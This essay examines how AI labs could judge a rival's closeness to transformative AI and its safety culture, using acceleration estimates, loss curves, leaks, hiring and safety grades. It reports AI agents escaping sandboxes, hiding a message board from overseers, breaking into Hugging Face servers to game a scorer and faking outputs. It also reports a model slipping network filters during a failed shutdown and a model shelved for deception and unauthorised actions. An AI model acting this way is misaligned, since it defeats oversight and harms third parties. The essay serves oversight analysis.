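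Anthropic has to compare its current pace with the fastest extended progress it has observed without much help from AI, so the threshold also depends on whether OpenAI's progress after 2024 counts. If it does, the baseline is already fast and Anthropic may be only a little above it. If only Anthropic's own history counts, its pace has about doubled.

A rival can't easily check which account is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic therefore has the most reason to withhold from competitors the evidence that would best help them judge its progress.

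Even the published part shows how much outsiders miss. The scores of Anthropic's later internal models make it hard to believe that the lab made a single jump with Mythos and then went back to its usual pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says one could argue for that view from public models alone.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had boosted its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the overall boost might plausibly be above two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In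 its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so Anthropic placed itself largely by judgement. Based on her reading of the assessment and the policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought by November that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

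Anthropic appears to have reached the same conclusion. According to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, the research administration organisation CASRAI found that Anthropic had changed its share prospectus by 10 November to say that it "has met", rather than "may imminently meet", its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development. The Financial Times then reported, on the eve of Anthropic's stock market listing, that the company had activated part of its safety framework.

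It is unclear from the accounts exactly what Anthropic activated. It probably declared the automated research threshold met, which brings in the measures that the policy attaches to that threshold. These include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour and risk reports with outside review, but not a pause. The accounts do not identify which of these measures Anthropic had put into effect. Meeting the threshold would also make Anthropic's model "highly capable" under its promises about competitors, although whether it has to delay still depends on what those competitors have.

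The statement is fairly credible because a false prospectus carries legal risks, but it may also appeal to investors. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, accused Anthropic of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improvement to potential investors as its competitive advantage.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

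This 88 percent is the share of changes in which a person took some part, while Anthropic's figure of more than 80 percent is the share of lines of code that Claude wrote. Both could be true of the same lab in the same week, so a rival couldn't tell who was ahead by comparing them.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, seemed to contradict the October account in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

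The two statements might both be true. AI could contribute a lot to each new model without raising the overall pace, if further improvements are also getting harder to find. The situation could also have changed in the weeks between them, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. The October account probably deserves more weight because it refers to a measured trend, and because a lab competing for customers and staff gains little by admitting that its AI has not sped it up. (It does gain something with regulators, who have less reason to step in.)

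### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI has disclosed a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text, a token being a word or part of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability p that it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. One does the same for every token and averages the results:

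loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

OpenAI put GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 percent.

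In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the record shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model's loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

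AI-driven research could produce such a change, but so could several other things. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the first alternative to rule out is that OpenAI was catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then have trained larger models in quick succession with compute it already had. On this account, human researchers did most of the work, and the graph looks steep because their results arrived together.

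Part of the pattern may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. If newer models use fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, which would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later fall look more sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small. The sample is also all code, so a lab that put more code into its training data could lower this loss without making its models much better at anything else.

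Broader measures of capability show no matching break. In Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers. A model that gets more out of extra tokens can score better on benchmarks than another with almost the same loss. Kaplan (2026) similarly writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, that reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, has greatly improved Anthropic's models while hardly changing their loss.

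Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. The two labs measured loss on different texts, so a competitor can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels, and can't tell from them which lab is ahead.

### Why more data may not settle it

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, argues that new data may not settle the dispute about automated research, because each side interprets the same data through its own assumptions. The evidence from 2026 fits this argument well. Someone who thinks compute is the bottleneck can attribute Anthropic's acceleration to a late gain from reasoning training, and OpenAI's to a backlog of human research. Someone who thinks research labour is the bottleneck can see both accelerations as the start of a feedback loop. DeepMind's steady index supports the first view, unless DeepMind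 is a few months behind the others. Both people could accept every published number and still assign the evidence very different likelihood ratios.

Better reporting would at least rule out some of these explanations. CSET and others want labs to disclose more, and the work of 2026 suggests which indicators would help most:

- **Scores of unreleased models, with dates.** METR used the day on which most employees could first use each model. This puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline.
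- **Loss, measured in a comparable way.** Mowshowitz wants every frontier lab to publish it, and would accept at first that outsiders could compare only models from the same lab.
- **Training compute for each model.** Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss plotted against it. If loss fell no faster than the extra compute would predict, better research would not be needed to explain the fall.
- **Compute for experiments, and headcount.** If a lab's pace doubled while both stayed level, hiring and extra chips could not be the reason.
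- **How often people have to correct or take over from AI.** Anthropic says this has fallen steadily for a year, including on the most open-ended tasks.
- **Forecasts of the next model's results.** Anthropic showed METR some of these privately.

Forecasts may be the best way to answer CSET's objection. People who expect compute to become the bottleneck should predict that Anthropic's pace will soon fall back, while those who expect a feedback loop should predict that it will rise well above two. The next few models would then provide evidence against one of these predictions.

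## Hiring, leaks and silence

A lab can redact a report, but it has much less control over its employees, who change jobs, talk to friends and reporters, and sometimes resign in public. A rival that can't test the lab's unreleased models may have no other source of recent information.

### Hiring and departures

Job advertisements show where a lab plans to put people. If a lab advertises for fifty specialists in automated experiments, it probably plans to expand that work, but rivals can't tell from the advertisements whether the experiments are succeeding. Labs also advertise more when they have just raised money. If most of the new jobs are in sales and customer support, the lab is most likely putting more effort into selling its products.

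Moves between labs are harder to fake, because someone has to change employers. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic was nearly eleven to one. By late 2026 Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the flow may have been an early sign of its progress. Engineers may also have moved because they hoped Anthropic's share price would rise, or the flow may have reflected Anthropic's rapid growth, since a lab that is hiring fast takes people from all its competitors.

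Heavy spending on hiring can mean that a lab is behind, not that it is close to transformative AI. In the summer of 2025, Meta ran the industry's most conspicuous hiring campaign, with offers that, according to Altman, included signing bonuses of $100 million. It was trying to catch up after its Llama 4 models had disappointed people. In October it cut about 600 jobs in the same AI division.

Departures are just as ambiguous, and they don't rule out that a lab is close to a breakthrough. OpenAI's chief technology officer and its chief research officer both announced that they were leaving on 25 September 2024, 13 days after the company released its first reasoning model. Senior people can raise money for their own companies most easily when the field is doing well, and ordinary turnover accounts for many other exits.

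Some people explain why they leave. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, after three years doing research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Coxon gave up a job at a leading lab to say this, so he probably believes it. But he described the two labs in the same terms, so his warning does not help much in judging which is closer. It also adds little to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which more than a thousand employees had already signed.

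A fall in engineer hiring could in principle be a better sign of automated research than a rise, because a rich and growing lab has fewer other reasons to cut hiring than to increase it. But the fall would probably come late. Suppose a lab wants ten times as much engineering work as last year. If AI makes each engineer four times as productive, the lab still needs 2.5 times as many engineers. It can manage with fewer only when AI makes each engineer more than ten times as productive. Anthropic, for example, seems to have been hiring heavily when its progress sped up in late 2025, so a rival waiting for that hiring to stop would have missed the acceleration.

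A fall in hiring can also have ordinary causes, such as a shortage of money or a reorganisation. If the whole software industry is recruiting fewer engineers because anyone can buy coding agents, a fall at one lab is not evidence about that lab's private models. The strongest evidence would be a lab that stops recruiting engineers while its spending on compute and its pace of releases keep rising, since a lab short of money would cut those too. Companies listed in the United States report their headcount once a year, so a rival could check part of this. But a lab could hide the change by moving its engineers to other teams.

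### What Q* turned out to be

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within days. On 22 November, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had earlier written to the board about a discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. Some people at OpenAI believed that a project called Q* might be a breakthrough toward AGI. One source said that the new model could solve certain math problems at a grade-school level when given vast computing resources. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what the model could do. A source told The Verge that the board had not received any such letter.

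Later evidence has weakened the claim about the letter's role. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review, which concluded that the board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about safety or the pace of development.

The project itself was real. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning in a project called Strawberry, formerly called Q*. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, that September, almost ten months after the original leak. OpenAI reported that a reasoning model solved 83 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published a history that connects Q* to o1, so the link depends on reporters' sources, but it is probably right.

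In November 2023, an outsider should have inferred that OpenAI had a method for mathematical reasoning that excited some of its staff. That was worth knowing but not very surprising, because OpenAI had published a paper in May on training models to check each step of a mathematical solution. The leak described a model solving grade-school math problems, which was not new, since GPT-4 already got 92 percent on a standard set of them. Whatever was impressive about Q* must have been in how it reached its answers or how it would improve with more compute, and the leak contained almost nothing about either.

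The leak gave no good reason to think that AGI was near. A rival that treated it as meeting the Charter's two-year trigger would have stood down, but nobody had built AGI by November 2025. Ignoring the leak would also have been a mistake, because reasoning models went on to change how every frontier lab trains its systems.

### The encryption rumours of November 2026

In the second half of November 2026, people on social media claimed that an AI lab had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted on 29 November that no public evidence confirmed a practical break.

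The next day the story seemed to gain support, though not independent confirmation. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Elon Musk had heard "from a few people" that a lab might have cracked RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, and that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the claim. Musk was repeating the rumour, and the agency was reacting to it. Musk also runs a competing lab, and he gave no sign of knowing more than anyone else online.

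Better-informed people made narrower claims. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi wrote that he had seen a "very significant" result that did not concern RSA (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. That same day, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. One describes a new way for a future quantum computer to attack lattice-based systems, though the attack would still need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the systems' security.

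For two days the rumour looked like a garbled version of these papers. Then the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that frontier labs had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Tangermann (2026) reported in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the lattice papers. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that sources told The New York Times the affected system was elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and banking apps.

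The rumour had apparently named the wrong system, but AI had found a weakness in encryption that people use every day. Martin's sceptical article of 1 December was right about the lattice papers, but anyone who concluded from it that there was nothing else to find would have been wrong by the next day. As with Q*, news that something had happened got out well before any reliable account of it. A rival could have learned from the rumour that some lab's internal model was doing original work in cryptography, but not how far that lab was from AGI.

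### The papers that stopped appearing

*Stalin and the Bomb* (David Holloway, 1994) recounts how the Soviet physicist Georgii Flyorov correctly inferred in 1942, from a lack of publications, that the Americans were trying to build an atomic bomb. In 1940 Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger, and had announced it in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response and no new papers on fission. The best-known nuclear physicists were also missing from the journals. He concluded that the Americans had made the work secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

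Flyorov had several advantages. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, so the absence of new ones was very surprising. They competed to publish first and would not normally have withheld results. As an expert, he also knew which papers to expect, including replies to his own discovery.

Even so, Flyorov was somewhat lucky. American physicists had begun to hold back fission papers in 1940 for fear of helping Germany, and the US government did not commit to a large effort until late 1941. If he had gone to the library a year earlier, he might have found much the same silence and inferred a bomb project that barely existed. Some of the missing physicists were working on radar. Soviet spies had meanwhile reported that British scientists thought a bomb was feasible, and those reports probably did more than his letter to start the Soviet project.

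AI labs offer no such contrast between open and secret periods. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training data and training compute, and its main competitors now withhold much the same information. Labs stay quiet about their methods whether they have found nothing or made a major breakthrough, so the likelihood ratio of this silence is close to 1.

Silence can be more informative when a lab avoids one topic but still publishes on related ones. In October and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-written proofs of famous theorems but nothing about weaknesses in everyday encryption, an obvious thing for a model good at mathematics to look for. Like the silence Flyorov noticed, this could suggest that they were keeping results secret. But labs that had looked and found nothing would have left the same gap. Attempts to break well-studied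 encryption nearly always fail, whereas fission research in 1940 was bound to produce something worth publishing.

The joint statement only partly ended that silence, because the two companies are withholding their "exact discovery timelines" and their methods, which attackers could use. An announcement without support is normally weak evidence. This one is stronger because the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to change their encryption faster, which it is unlikely to have done on the companies' word alone.

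Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found the weaknesses "separately". According to The New York Times' sources, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI replicated the finding in November. As with the paired proofs, OpenAI may have heard a rumour first, which would make its success poor evidence that it was level with Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell whether it did without the missing dates.

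### Could a lab hide a breakthrough for months?

In the AI Futures Project essay on secret AGI, Kokotajlo predicted that by default only a few teams in an internal silo, plus the lab's leaders and security staff, would know what the newest systems could do. He expected labs to tighten their security. He also expected automated research to need fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China.

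Google's controversial Dragonfly project stayed hidden from the public for over a year before it leaked. The Intercept revealed it in August 2018 and reported that work had begun in the spring of 2017 and that a few hundred people at Google knew about it. A few dozen people could probably keep such a project secret for longer, especially if AI agents did most of the work, since agents have no social ties to people at other labs and their owner can log everything they do.

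A common objection is that a lab can't stay silent because it has to show customers and investors what it can do. This is a good reason to doubt that a lab could stay silent for years, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could for months, since it can keep selling older models in the meantime. Anthropic, for example, has paused general releases of its newest models but still sells older ones. Kokotajlo concedes that secrecy would be much harder if AGI could only learn its skills from millions of interactions with customers, though he doesn't expect that.

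Foreign intelligence services are a bigger obstacle to secrecy, but what they learn doesn't necessarily reach a competing lab. Kokotajlo points out that the Manhattan Project kept its work from Congress but failed to keep it from the Soviet Union. He expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret American AGI project even if the American public does not. A rival American lab would be uninformed, much as Congress was, unless an intelligence agency briefed it.

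The encryption findings give some support to both sides. If Anthropic knew about the weakness in October, the public went at least a month without confirmation that it existed. Rumours had begun by mid-November, but they were about the wrong system. The two labs had also told the government, and each person they told could have leaked it. A lab that told nobody might have kept the secret longer.

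On this evidence, a lab could probably hide the details of a breakthrough for several months, though vague news of it would often get out sooner. The details matter most for a stand-down commitment, because rumours of breakthroughs are common even when no lab is close to transformative AI.

### Employees who speak

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for managing the most serious safety risks. Developers can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company.

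These rules do little to help a rival, because an employee who told a competitor that AGI was six months away would get no protection from them and would probably be breaking a confidentiality agreement. Employees could also testify publicly. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that New York City Council speaker Julie Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to testify and asked Coxon to appear on 5 October. But a witness who revealed a lab's technical secrets at a public hearing could still face legal trouble.

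Employees can also share information with outsiders as part of their job, though how much they may share is in dispute at OpenAI. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the end of September. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate a July incident. In that incident, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

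OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals with METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

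The researchers gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still drawing up rules for an unprecedented investigation. They said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang, they said, had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. They also denied leaking information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site.

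Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the company has not published its evidence. A lab does need to punish serious breaches of confidentiality, and the three people may sincerely but wrongly believe they stayed within the rules. But whoever is right, Korbak and colleagues argue, employees who don't know what the rules allow will be afraid to speak. If so, the silence of OpenAI's remaining safety staff is now weaker evidence that they have nothing to report.

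### What open sources can reveal

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, examined how much investigators can learn from public sources and commercial security data. They interviewed 14 experts and rated 12 kinds of evidence. They aimed to detect AI systems operating outside human control, whereas the last column below applies their findings to how close a rival is to transformative AI.

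| Evidence | How feasible it is to observe from outside | Use for judging a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Shows spending and plans |
| Public code repositories, including leaked access keys | High | Slight, since labs keep their main research code private |
| Conversations with AI that users have posted | High | Covers released models only |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | Might show heavy use, but not for what |
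| AI systems copying themselves or making unexpected connections | Low, but high with a regulator's access | Reveals accidents more than progress |
| Internal usage logs, cloud providers' logs and billing records | Closed to the public | Probably the best of these |

The most visible evidence is mostly about money or released products. Billing records and internal logs could show how much of a lab's research its own AI systems were doing, but only the lab and its cloud providers have them.

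Bollinger and colleagues also considered missing traces, such as a person's lack of any online history. Investigators increasingly treat this as suspicious, but the experts advised using such gaps only to decide where to look next. They also warned that AI companies may have commercial motives for telling dramatic stories about their own systems, and even for their safety disclosures.

The study recommends giving regulators the power to compel disclosure of the closed records, backed by audits from trusted third parties. A competing lab would still have to rely on the regulator or the auditor to tell it what the records showed.

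## Judging a rival's safety culture

Under OpenAI's Charter, a rival that is close to AGI must also be value-aligned and safety-conscious before OpenAI has to stop competing with it. These two qualities are harder to judge than closeness because testers can give two labs' models the same tasks, but there is no agreed scale for how careful a lab is. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it wanted "safety cases", which are structured arguments from evidence about how risky a system is. It called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

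Safety culture means the habits, incentives and decision rules that determine whether a lab acts on evidence of danger when doing so would set it back. The Charter clause matters most when a lab may be months from AGI with a competitor right behind it, and no lab has yet faced that pressure. An observer has to extrapolate from smaller tests, and a lab that accepted a two-week delay in 2026 might still refuse a six-month one under that pressure.

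### Good aims and careful conduct

A lab can be "value-aligned" in its aims without being "safety-conscious" in its conduct, and its good aims can contribute to the unsafe conduct. For example, a charity might run a lab because it wants AGI to cure diseases, and plan to give the results away. If the staff believe that every week of delay means more deaths, they might let their newest agents run overnight with nobody watching.

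A lab can be safety-conscious without being value-aligned. For example, its owner might want AGI in order to dominate everyone else. He wouldn't want to lose control of it himself, so he might keep his models off the internet, test each one for months and stop training at the first bad sign. A competitor that helped this lab would be helping him dominate everyone else.

Who owns a lab, who can dismiss its chief executive and which customers it turns away are mostly evidence about its aims, while what its staff did when a test went wrong is mostly evidence about its conduct. For example, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute is some evidence of what Anthropic wants, but very little evidence of whether it monitors its own test environments properly.

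### Which evidence is hard to fake

The evidence about conduct varies a lot in how much it would cost a careless lab to produce.

| Evidence | Cost to a careless lab of producing it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policies | Very low | The lab can rewrite them |
| Grades from outside raters | Low to moderate | Raters see mostly what the lab shows them |
| Detailed reports on its own incidents | Moderate to high | The lab chooses which incidents to report, and when |
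| Releases delayed at a loss | High | The lab may have had other reasons to delay |

Published safety policies have been poor predictors of how a lab will behave. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some of the companies cited competitors' behaviour as a condition.

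### The AI Safety Index

The Index is the best-known attempt to grade labs from outside. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came from public documents and benchmark results, and the institute surveyed the companies to fill gaps. Seven experts then graded each company in each domain against an absolute standard, and each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

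| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- |

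The "existential safety" domain is the closest to what the Charter is about, and it is the industry's weakest.

Leaving out the Index's information-sharing domain doesn't change the order of the three leading companies, which partly answers the common objection that the Index rewards disclosure more than practice. That domain has ten of the 37 indicators, according to the institute's two-page summary, and each of the three companies got its best grade there. Converting their letter grades in the other five domains to points and averaging them gives Anthropic 2.4, OpenAI about 2.0 and Google DeepMind 1.8.

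But disclosure also affects the other five domains, because the experts can't give a company credit for work it keeps private. Two secretive labs would get similar grades even if one were careful and the other careless. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

The timing of this edition shows how much outside raters can miss. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. OpenAI came first in risk assessment, thanks to its broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. By then OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another forbidden messages inside its systems for three weeks, and an internal team had noticed some of this. Nobody on the panel could have known. (The panel did recommend that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use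 rather than after.)

OpenAI also did not say in the Charter how careful a "safety-conscious" rival has to be. By these grades, Anthropic qualifies if it only has to be more careful than OpenAI, but no company qualifies if a rival has to meet an absolute standard, such as a B.

### When two labs tested each other

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests each had run on the other's public models. The labs used simulated scenarios to see whether the models would assist misuse, flatter users, commit sabotage or try to preserve themselves, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Techzine also reported that each lab temporarily relaxed its safety filters for the other, so the tests measured the models more than the filters.

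Neither lab found a seriously misaligned model. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. Anthropic's Claude models were more cautious, but they regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

The exercise showed that competitors can test each other's work and publish unwelcome results. It was limited evidence about safety culture because it measured models' behavior rather than managers' decisions, and covered only public models in invented situations. An internal research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible for OpenAI's worst incident of 2026, and a test of public models would have missed that model.

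The labs do not seem to have published a second round. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the tests, following a dispute over its terms of use.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's record in 2026 is the hardest case for judging a lab's safety culture, because it includes both an alarming failure and some of the most expensive precautions any lab has taken.

OpenAI published its own account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had been testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, but let them install software through a shared package service.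 The agents found that they could use that service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

The first message dates from 12 May, during a training run. An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not know about the board or grasp how much it mattered. In early July the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords and keys that people had left exposed online, and over the next two days the agents broke into many of Hugging Face's servers.

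Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. The company linked the two incidents the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. It had tools that monitor an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run them on these tests. OpenAI concluded that the current version of these tools would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

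Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of a command, though only in small trials.

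This is much better evidence than outsiders normally get. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data, and redacted little that the investigators considered important. But the investigation was about the agents, and a rival judging safety culture would mostly want to know about the company. Greenblatt notes in a summary that the agreed scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well OpenAI investigated, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. On those questions, a rival has to rely on OpenAI's own account.

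### Two pauses and a shelved model

On 7 August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August it announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also began monitoring far more of its internal work, which took about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models used.

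OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

On 20 September another internal model got out of a restricted training environment. It used a gap in the network filtering to send a research question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI abandoned that training run and suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed work on 1 October. OpenAI's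 *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had a central system that could stop a model within 35 seconds of an order.

Days after the September pause began, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it kept to what users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

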